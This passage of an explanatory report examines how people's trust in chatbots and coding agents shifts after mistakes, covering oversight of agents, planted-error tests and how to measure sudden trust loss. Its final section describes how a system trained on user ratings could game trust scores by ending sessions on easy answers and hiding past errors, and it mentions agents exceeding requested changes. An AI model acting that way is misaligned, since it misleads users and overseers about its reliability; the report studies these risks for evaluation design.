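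In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among the others. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from that one failure, but their checking stayed high throughout. In the driving simulator described earlier, by contrast, drivers' monitoring of the road fell back as quickly as it had risen.

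The early failure also seemed to protect students from the wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 who had met a failure before, 2 accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. But nearly all of this difference came from the shorter sessions:

| Correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
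| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted through the longer sessions, even though the extra checking did.

Checking also fails if people don't take in what they see. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to check it. If a check catches only half of the errors, it is worth the effort only when more than 20% of answers are wrong, so the user who believes that 19% are wrong would, by her own estimate, do better not to check.

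### Experiencing a failure and hearing about one

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same kind of simulation to separate the effect of experiencing failures from the effect of being warned about them. They told all 23 participants that the aid might fail, and about half also saw it miss two of ten faults during training.

People who had seen the aid miss faults in training did much better at first. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of them failed to notice before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. At the second miss, the figures were 18% and 22%. Seeing a single miss in the main session had apparently improved detection about as much as the training had.

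The extra vigilance applied only to the function that had failed. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings relevant to the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74% of participants accepted it, in almost equal numbers from each group. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study that found the opposite pattern. False diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more while the aid was silent. The samples were small, so a modest effect on the other function could have gone unnoticed.

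This narrow reaction is closer to good calibration than the traveller's distrust of everything. But it has a drawback for oversight, in which people check an AI's outputs or actions and can correct or stop them. An overseer who has learned from one kind of failure may be unprepared for a different kind.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's advice instead of properly examining the evidence. The experiments above contradict this less than they seem to. Practice can teach people either to check a system or that they needn't, depending on whether it fails while they are using it. Even after experiencing failures, some people still missed errors.

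### Planting errors on purpose

If failures keep people alert, an organisation could deliberately insert some. The system would occasionally give an overseer a false output, then reveal that it was false before it did any harm.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment whose method could be used to safely show people what they had missed. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, sometimes after asking for permission. While 1,053 paid testers worked with it, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, but approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic used the planted command only to count how many testers noticed it.

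Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that planted errors should cover every function the overseer is responsible for. The planted errors should also be about as hard to spot as real ones, since people who kept seeing absurd errors would learn to look for those.

Planted errors could also make trust less accurate. If 2% of a chatbot's ordinary answers are wrong and a company replaces a tenth of its answers with planted errors, a user who can't tell which errors were planted will see an error rate of about 12%. Given the costs above, she will check everything, although checking the ordinary answers isn't worthwhile. The company could avoid this by telling her immediately which errors it had planted, so that she leaves them out of her estimate of the error rate.

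She would also learn what share of errors she misses, which she can rarely tell from ordinary use. If she catches 5 of 20 planted errors, and they are as hard to spot as real ones, she has probably noticed only about a quarter of the real errors.

### Why distrusting everything helps so little

The case against sudden losses of trust is that they tend to lower reliance on good and bad outputs alike. Return to the chatbot that gets 98% of emails and 60% of timetables right, and to the traveller with 30 emails to write and 10 trains to look up. With checks costing 10 and missed errors costing 100, her choices compare as follows:

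| What she checks | Cost of checking | Expected cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 460 | 460 |
| Everything | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Only the timetables | 100 | 60 | 160 |

A general loss of trust saves her 60, while losing trust only in the timetables would save her 300. A mistake can even make people less selective. In the betting game, for example, confident errors left participants worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

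Losing trust can also lead people to reject good advice. In Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues' *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could revise their own. On average, the model was more accurate than the participants. Some participants learned the real outcome after each couple, and the researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model's predictions.

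Seeing the outcomes increased reliance on the model overall. But when moving towards the model had made someone's prediction worse, that person tended to rely on it less for the next couple and to predict less accurately. One bad case led these people to rely less on a model that was better at forecasting than they were.

Lost trust probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Participants who never learned the outcomes, and so couldn't know that the model had misled them, showed the same pattern at a little under a third of the size, just short of statistical significance. Ahn and colleagues also ran this analysis to explore their data, not to test a prediction they had made in advance.

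Feedback can also make reliance more extreme without making it more appropriate. In the same study, among people who saw the outcomes, the share of revisions that moved away from the model's advice rose from 3% to 7%, and the share that went further than the model recommended rose from 8% to 21%. Large moves in either direction made predictions less accurate. Finding out that one answer was wrong doesn't necessarily help a user judge which later answers to doubt.

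Distrust can also make people slower to respond when a system asks for help. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people moved boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. For half of them, the robot performed badly in the second of two games, breaking eight boxes and putting four others in the wrong place. This group's trust fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, far more than after any of the single mistakes described earlier. Their average response time to the robot's calls for help rose from 15 to 30 seconds, while people with a working robot became faster.

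Response times varied greatly, so a few people may account for much of the increase. Ignoring the robot was also fairly sensible in a game where it might drop the next box. But an overseer who reacts this way to an agent's request for help could leave a problem unattended when the agent does need a person.

### False alarms

The effect on oversight also depends on whether a system has raised a false alarm or missed a real problem. Bahner and colleagues distinguish between acting on a warning and taking no precautions when there is no warning. Several studies suggest that false alarms and misses affect these two responses differently, although researchers still debate whether the responses are independent. After a miss, people have reason to watch more closely when there is no warning, but a false alarm gives them reason to ignore the next alarm, which may be real.

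Ignoring a warning can be reasonable when checking it costs more than the expected loss from an error. Suppose a chatbot marks 20 answers as doubtful and only one is wrong. If checking them all costs $200 and prevents a $100 loss, a user is better off ignoring the warnings, even though she will miss the error. Telling her to take them more seriously would not solve this. The chatbot would have to mark fewer correct answers, or checking would have to become cheaper.

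A coding agent's permission requests create a similar problem. Most of them concern safe commands, so they resemble alarms that are nearly always false.

### Does distrust spread to other systems?

A mistake by one system may also affect trust in other systems. How far distrust *should* spread depends on what the systems share. If two assistants run on the same language model, a mistake by one is evidence about the other's reliability. The traveller might switch from her chatbot to a competitor's travel app without realising that the app uses the same model and may have the same weakness in geography.

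Some evidence suggests that people's attitudes to different AI systems are fairly separate. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023, when many people had barely used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which made them less afraid of that chatbot and more realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of familiar uses of AI, such as medicine, but not of more abstract ones. However, the experiment tested a first encounter, and people may generalise more from a failure than from a pleasant conversation.

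When a person and an AI work together, observers also have to decide whom to blame for mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician performing an ultrasound scan, and combined their ratings with earlier data from 157 people on academic advising. Some participants saw the human expert make errors, and in some versions an AI caught them. The errors lowered trust in the expert, but trust in the AI did not detectably change.

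That reaction is reasonable, because the AI made no mistakes in this study. The study shows that blame for a human error need not spread to the AI, but it does not cover blame for an AI's error. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the fall in trust was significantly larger for the expert than for the AI.

In the medical scenario, participants rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI automatically monitored the whole scan (5.7 on average) than when there was no AI (4.6). Visible oversight may therefore increase trust in whoever is being supervised. The reverse arrangement, in which a person checks an AI's work, is worth testing because a human check that rarely catches anything could make the AI seem more trustworthy than it is.

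The more troubling case for oversight is when a professional passes on an AI's mistake as her own advice. Her clients may blame her and keep trusting the AI, while she may know that the AI was responsible. Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover this case.

### Errors that don't look like errors

The errors that are easiest to notice, and so most likely to lower an overseer's trust, are not always the most harmful. The advice about seasickness tablets did the traveller no harm, because no one would act on it. If the chatbot had confidently given her an outdated visa rule, she might have kept trusting it until a border guard turned her away. A user's trust may therefore depend on how silly a system's mistakes look rather than how much damage they do.

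Removing only the absurd mistakes could even make oversight worse, because users would check less while the plausible errors remained.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% often encountered output that was plausible but wrong.

Frequent objections from users don't guarantee that they are catching the serious errors either. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, whether they wrote code alongside the agent or left the writing to it. The security of the code differed much more:

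| Who wrote the code | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 |
| Agent, with the user relying on it fully | 0.47 |

Users who relied fully on a coding agent objected about as often as other users did, but their code ended up with roughly three times as many new vulnerabilities as code that users and the agent wrote together. The agent's role may not explain the whole difference, because an automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities and people may leave the writing to an agent on different kinds of project.

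### How people supervise AI agents

Agents make oversight harder because they take actions as well as answer questions. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code, so reading the code is not enough to catch it.

Developers supervise their agents, at least while they are learning what to expect. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an observational study, found that developers followed an agent's work as it happened for 84% of their prompts, although they could have done something else while it ran. In Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, 57% of respondents reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when necessary. The first figure is a share of prompts and the second is a share of respondents, so they don't show that supervision declined.

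As users gain experience with agents, they give them more freedom but also interrupt them more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's usage data, new Claude Code users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

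The two trends fit together if experienced users have changed how they supervise. Users who approve everything in advance can no longer stop a bad step by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't prove that they are more vigilant, but it is evidence that they haven't simply stopped paying attention.

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. They seem to give these requests little scrutiny, although a careful user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they are more critical when a decision concerns the direction of the work.

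The planted command is better evidence of carelessness, because the correct response was to refuse it and only 13.6% of the testers did. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if a run of harmless requests makes people complacent. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to justify approving actions automatically. Even so, the testers were paid professionals, and the command was obviously dangerous.

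Knowing that agents can cause harm does not appear to make developers more careful. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

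The survey doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because developers who give agents more freedom may also follow news about them more closely, and all of the answers were self-reported. The survey also measured whether people knew about incidents, not whether they had experienced them. Its result resembles that of the life-support simulation, where most people who had only heard a warning still missed the first failure.

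Developers' own experience seems to have a more specific effect. Those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for were more likely to want it to check with them before departing from a plan (59% compared with 34%). Those who had stepped in because it used too much time or money were more likely to want a check when it used more than expected (63% compared with 20%). There was no such link for risky commands. People seem to want supervision where they have seen agents go wrong, and they mostly see the problems that are easy to notice.

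Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much freedom an agent got, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2%. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained, and some of it may reflect individual developers making sensible distinctions. But the small effect of the activity suggests that developers don't share a clear view of where agents need watching.

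These studies do not follow the same users before and after a serious mistake, so they can't show whether a sudden loss of trust improves supervision or how long any improvement lasts. That may soon become harder to find out. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated approval the default in Claude Code. When the classifier blocks a dangerous action, the agent usually finds a safer route by itself, so the user may never learn of a near miss that might have changed how much she trusts the agent. Many users would also be unlikely to discover such near misses later, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

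## How should an evaluation measure sudden changes in trust?

To detect a sudden loss of trust, researchers have to follow each person through a series of answers. If they only compare average trust before and after a mistake, they can't tell whether one user gave up on the chatbot or many users became slightly more cautious.

### What an average hides

Suppose ten users each rate their trust in a chatbot at 80 out of 100, and the average after a mistake is 72. Every user may have lost 8 points, or one user may have lost all 80 and the rest nothing. Reporting the standard deviation would distinguish these cases, since it would be 0 in the first and 24 in the second, but it wouldn't show when the loss happened.

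Sudden losses of trust at different moments average out to a gradual decline, so plotting the average rating after every turn can't show whether each person's trust fell suddenly. Lining up the ratings around the mistake solves this only if everyone reacts to the same mistake. Lining them up around each person's largest drop would always make the average appear to drop suddenly, because even random ratings have a largest drop.

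Averages can also miss a loss completely if unhappy users leave. If two of the ten users fall from 80 to 20 and stop using the chatbot, the average among the remaining eight is still 80. Including the two who left, it is 68. Researchers therefore need to keep asking users about their trust after they stop using the system.

*The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people each answered 30 questions on grammar, travel and images with help from an AI. After learning whether the AI had been right, they estimated its future accuracy from 0 to 100. On average, they seemed to revise their estimates about half as much as they should have according to a Bayesian calculation. But 67.3% of the time they didn't change their estimate at all, and when they did, the revisions were close to the Bayesian amount. The average therefore describes few of the individual responses. The size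 of the revisions doesn't prove that people update almost perfectly, because it leaves out the times they should have revised their estimate and didn't.

A user's trust can also change while her rating stays the same. Suppose her trust declines steadily from 84 to 82, 80, 78, 76 and 74, but she rounds to the nearest ten. She will report 80 five times and then 70, which looks like a sudden drop. An evaluation should count a drop as sudden only if it is clearly larger than the steps in which that person usually answers.

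### Questionnaires, bets and behaviour

A questionnaire at the end of a study can cover several aspects of trust, but it can't show when trust changed. It can also miss changes in behaviour. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. For about half of them, the AI also highlighted the words behind its advice. People who saw the highlighting switched to correct advice more often, but their average trust was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.45 for those who didn't see it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI more tended to follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did.

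Asking users to rate their trust after each turn can show when it changes. It also lets a system respond right away. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, proposes giving users explanations when their trust is low. Answers to a concrete question, such as how many of the next 20 answers will be right, are easier to compare with the system's actual accuracy than a general trust score. But asking users frequently may change how their trust develops.

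Bets give people a reason to answer carefully. Dhuliawala and colleagues preferred them to asking about confidence because what people report can differ from what they do. Their participants gained or lost the amount they staked, so anyone who cared only about average winnings should have staked the full 10 cents whenever they were more than 50% sure, whether they were 60% or 95% sure. Smaller bets must therefore partly reflect dislike of risk, and a one-cent drop in a bet doesn't correspond to any particular drop in expected accuracy.

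Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to pay with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which gives people an incentive to bid what a tool is worth to them. Each participant receives some money and bids the most she would pay to use the tool. A computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays it, uses the tool, and earns 50 cents if the tool succeeds. If the price is higher, she pays nothing and can't use the tool.

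Her bid determines whether she buys, but not what she pays. Suppose she thinks the tool has a 50% chance of succeeding, so using it is worth 25 cents to her. If she bids 35 cents and the price is 30, she pays 5 cents more than the tool is worth. If she bids 15 cents and the price is 20, she misses a bargain. Bidding 25 cents avoids both mistakes. Her bid still depends partly on her attitude to risk, and repeating the procedure after every answer would interrupt the conversation.

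Acceptance rates come closer to ordinary use, but on their own they don't show whether reliance is appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people changed their decisions after seeing its advice. A user who accepts 90% of answers may be rejecting the 10% that are wrong, or a random 10%. Checking rates have a similar problem, so researchers should record what people check and whether they find the error.

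Time to abandonment measures the most visible reaction to a mistake, but people also leave because they have what they need. In an experiment, researchers could give everyone the same number of questions and count someone as having abandoned the chatbot if they choose a search engine for five questions in a row. With this design, researchers could also see whether the person comes back.

### Finding a jump in the data

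Interrupted time series analysis estimates how far people's responses depart from their earlier trend after an event. Dhuliawala and colleagues used this equation for participants who saw five confidently wrong answers:

bet = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × question number + *β*₂ × after + adjustments + random error

*β*₀ is the starting level and *β*₁ is the usual change from one question to the next. "After" is 0 up to question 15 and 1 from then on, so *β*₂ is the step. The adjustments account for a person's bet tending to resemble the previous few. The estimate of −1.4 for *β*₂ means that bets after the errors were 1.4 cents lower than the earlier trend predicted.

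The equation can give a step even when bets fall gradually. If bets had fallen by a total of 1.4 cents in equal steps over the five questions after the errors, then stayed level for the remaining 40, the equation without its adjustments would still give a step of about −1.1. The errors were on questions 11 to 15, and the equation treats any fall during those questions as part of the "before" period. To test for a sudden drop, researchers would have to compare this equation, for each person, with one that allows a gradual decline.

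Change-point detection measures sudden changes in trust by searching a person's ratings for the turn where a step fits best. The table shows two invented users whose trust falls from about 80 to about 40. The error is the sum of the squared distances between the ratings and the best-fitting step or straight line.

| Ratings over ten turns | Error of a single step | Error of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
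| 81, 79, 80, 82, 78, 41, 39, 40, 42, 38 | 20 | 917 |
| 80, 76, 71, 67, 62, 58, 53, 49, 44, 40 | 406 | 1 |

Real ratings are noisier, and a search through every possible turn will sometimes find an apparent jump by chance. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by using a control group that sees no mistake. They could choose a cut-off that only 5% of the control group exceeds, then apply it to people who saw a mistake. If 15% of those people exceed it, the mistake probably caused a jump in about 10% of them.

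Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict each bet from the previous ones. Its internal state changed most around the inserted errors, and more after confidently wrong answers than after right answers given with low confidence. These changes may help locate moments that matter. They show that the errors helped predict later bets, but those bets could still have changed gradually.

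Survival analysis is the natural way to measure abandonment. It estimates the chance that someone still using the chatbot leaves on the next turn, and it accounts for people who haven't left by the end of the study. Suppose 12 of the 80 people still using the chatbot just after a mistake leave on the next turn. That is 15%, compared with perhaps 2% in the control group. If the rate soon returns to 2%, the mistake caused a brief rise in departures. If it settles at 6%, the mistake also made the remaining users more likely to leave later.

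Mixture models estimate how many people belong to each of several types, such as people whose trust declines gradually, changes suddenly or stays the same. The models need to include sudden change as an explicit type, and researchers should check the types on participants whose data they didn't use to define them.

High overall accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model can predict sudden jumps in trust. In a driving simulation, Kaneko and Yamada's model of too much and too little trust was 98% accurate. But if trust jumps on one turn in fifty, a model that never predicts a jump will also be right 98% of the time about whether trust jumps. A fairer test would measure accuracy only on the turns just after a mistake.

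### Rejecting the right answers or the wrong ones

Even a clear jump doesn't show whether the user is now relying on the chatbot more appropriately. To find out, Schemmer and colleagues asked people for an answer before and after they saw the AI's advice. They then calculated two figures:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

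Suppose a user answers a series of two-option questions and disagrees with the chatbot on 50 of them. The chatbot is right on 40 of these, and she is right on the other 10. The table compares her behaviour before a mistake by the chatbot with two possible reactions to it.

| | Switched to right advice | Kept her own right answer | Followed the chatbot | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 32 of 40 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 39 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
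| After it, distrusts everything | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 18 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| After it, distrusts selectively | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 34 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Both reactions raise her relative self-reliance from 30% to 80%, so they look equally good if you measure only how well she resists wrong advice. But if she distrusts everything, she also rejects 16 right answers she would have accepted before and ends up with fewer right answers overall.

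In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 72% to 69%. People therefore made better use of correct advice without clearly becoming more likely to follow wrong advice.

A single combined score can hide this distinction, since it can rise simply because people follow more advice and most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. In one comparison, people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

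Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used a simpler measure that includes these cases. It counts someone who keeps a wrong answer after the AI agrees with it as relying on the AI too much, even if the advice made no difference. But leaving these cases out can miss a real effect of the advice, because a chatbot that confirms a user's mistake may stop her from looking up the answer.

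Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. Many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer, and committing to one may make them think harder about the advice. Researchers could give some participants the chatbot's answer straight away and compare their final accuracy with that of people who answered first.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss for the user. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions.

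In the example, suppose 35 of the 50 disagreements concern visas, where the chatbot is right 34 times, and 15 concern trains, where it is right only 6 times. If the topic is the only clue, the best policy is to follow the chatbot on visas and ignore it on trains, which gives 43 right answers. Before the mistake, the user followed the chatbot 39 times and got 35 right answers. If she had used those 39 times to follow it on all the visa questions and four of the train questions, she would have averaged 42.2, the best possible result for that number.

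| | Right in the end | Best possible when following the chatbot that often | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 35 | 42.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| After it, distrusts everything | 24 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| After it, distrusts selectively | 40 | 42.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Before the mistake, she relied on the chatbot about as often as she should have, but on the wrong questions. If she then distrusts everything, she replaces that loss with a much larger one from following the chatbot too rarely. Distrusting selectively removes most of the discrimination loss, but she still gets only 40 answers right, the same as someone who always follows the chatbot. Guo and colleagues' baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. They divide each loss by the gap between this baseline and the best policy, which is 3 here.

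They applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. People did follow it slightly too often, but most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, the AI judged hotel reviews so much better than people did that participants would have done better by always following it. A test like that provides little evidence about whether people can be selective, because being selective would barely improve their results.

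The best policy is hard to calculate for open conversation because every question may be different, so a program can't estimate how often the chatbot is right on each one. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar cases and calculating upper and lower limits. A chatbot study could do the same with broad topics, although the results would depend on how the researchers chose the groups.

### A test in live conversation

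Alipour and colleagues found that most research on trust and the uncanny valley has relied on pictures or imagined situations. A better test should use a real conversation. Jones and colleagues' experiments are a good starting point. Participants answered 30 questions alone and rated their confidence, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each and answered again.

Five conversations are too few to distinguish a jump from a decline. A longer version could give people 60 short questions over several days and pay them for right answers. They could use a search engine instead of the chatbot at any point, though it would take longer. One group would go through these stages:

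| Questions | What the chatbot does | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Answers correctly | Each person's starting trust and how much their ratings normally vary |
| 21 | Makes one planted mistake | The immediate change in trust and use |
| 22–50 | Answers correctly | Whether trust and use recover, and which recovers first |
| 51–60 | Answers correctly, except for two plausible mistakes | Whether people catch errors without rejecting good answers |

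Half of the people who see a planted mistake would see it at question 6, and the other half at question 21. A control group would get a correct answer to question 21. Researchers should compare the early and late groups after the same number of answers following the mistake, so that both have had equal time to recover.

The planted mistakes should vary independently in severity and in how easy the question is for people. A wrong departure time could delay a traveller by ten minutes or make her miss the last train of the day, though the question is equally easy in both cases. Other people should judge the severity of the mistakes beforehand, as they did for Freel and colleagues. To measure directly how hard the questions are for people, researchers could copy Jones and colleagues, who had 90 people answer their questions in advance. The share who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88% across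 the questions.

A live language model may not behave as the study requires. Jones and colleagues found that their assistant sometimes struggled to defend a false answer coherently, which would make a planted mistake easier to notice. The model may also make unplanned mistakes. Researchers would have to check the transcripts and record both problems.

Evaluators also need to know who noticed the mistake. Asking immediately would alert people who had missed it, so it is better to wait until the end of the session and ask people to mark any answers they thought were wrong. The main comparison with the control group should include everyone who was shown the mistake, because those who noticed it probably know more or pay closer attention than average. A second version, in which people learn the correct answer after every question, would show how they react when nobody can miss the mistake.

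After every turn, the software should record the person's first and final answers, any checks they made, the time taken, and whether they chose the chatbot or the search engine. At least one late mistake should be of a different kind from the first, to show whether any extra vigilance extends to other kinds of mistakes.

### Sample size, debriefing and new models

The study would need more people than most earlier studies. Dhuliawala and colleagues had 27 to 40 people in each condition, and Jones and colleagues' first experiment had about 40. Anthis and colleagues calculated that a sample of 577 would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 175 people in each group for the same chance.

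Jumps that affect few people are harder to detect. Suppose 5% of the control group show an apparent jump in trust by chance, compared with 10% of those who see a mistake. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Two levels each of severity, timing and difficulty make eight kinds of planted mistake, so about 55 people could see each kind. Researchers could then compare about 220 people who saw a mild mistake with 220 who saw a severe one. The study would need about 875 people if they all learn the correct answers, and another 875 for the version in which they don't. If only half of the people shown a mistake in that second version notice it, the average effect will be about half as large, and detecting it would take roughly four times as many people.

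Before recruiting anyone, researchers should simulate users whose trust drops suddenly and users whose trust declines gradually, and check that their analysis can tell them apart. Jones and colleagues used simulations to choose their sample size. Publishing the cut-off for a sudden drop in advance would also help, because someone who sees the data first can usually find a cut-off that produces an interesting result.

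An evaluation that plants mistakes has to deceive people. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception and explained everything afterwards. The warning may lower trust from the start, but it should do so equally in every group. The debriefing should correct each false answer individually, because someone may remember a wrong visa rule after forgetting where it came from. It should also tell participants that the researchers planted the mistake, so they don't blame the real product. Questions about medicines or other urgent decisions are best left out.

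Results will also become outdated as models improve. Even an accurate error rate can describe a chatbot that nobody uses a year later. Scripted mistakes help because researchers can repeat them with a newer model. But users change too, and a mistake that seemed ordinary when chatbots often made it may shock them once it is rare. Researchers should record the model version, the dates and each participant's experience with AI, and rerun a small part of the study every year with new participants. Raees and Papangelis found that seven of the 22 experiments used simulated AI. Those results don't depend on a particular model, but it is less clear that they apply to any real one.

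### How a company could raise its trust score

If companies competed on trust scores, they could raise their scores without making their chatbots more reliable. A severe error lowered trust most when it came last, so Freel and colleagues suggest that a system could place its weaker answers early and end on accurate, confident ones. It could also hide past errors and corrections. They didn't test deliberate manipulation, so they present these as risks to investigate. A system trained to maximise users' ratings might also learn to end each session on an easy question without anyone intending it.

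An evaluation can ask users to rate their trust at random moments, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a good ending. Freel and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs that keep outputs in their original order. Evaluators could then compare users' trust with the full record, including mistakes the users never noticed.

Measures of appropriate reliance are harder to manipulate, but a company that chose its own test could still score well by planting only mistakes that almost everyone would reject, such as a sea crossing to landlocked Graz. Someone independent should therefore choose the questions and the mistakes, and keep them secret until the test.

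An evaluation should never treat higher trust by itself as the target. Suppose users of two chatbots expect 90% of answers to be right, but one chatbot gets 95% right and the other 70%. Measuring trust alone would rate the two chatbots as equally successful, even though users have reason to trust the first 5 points more and the second 20 points less.
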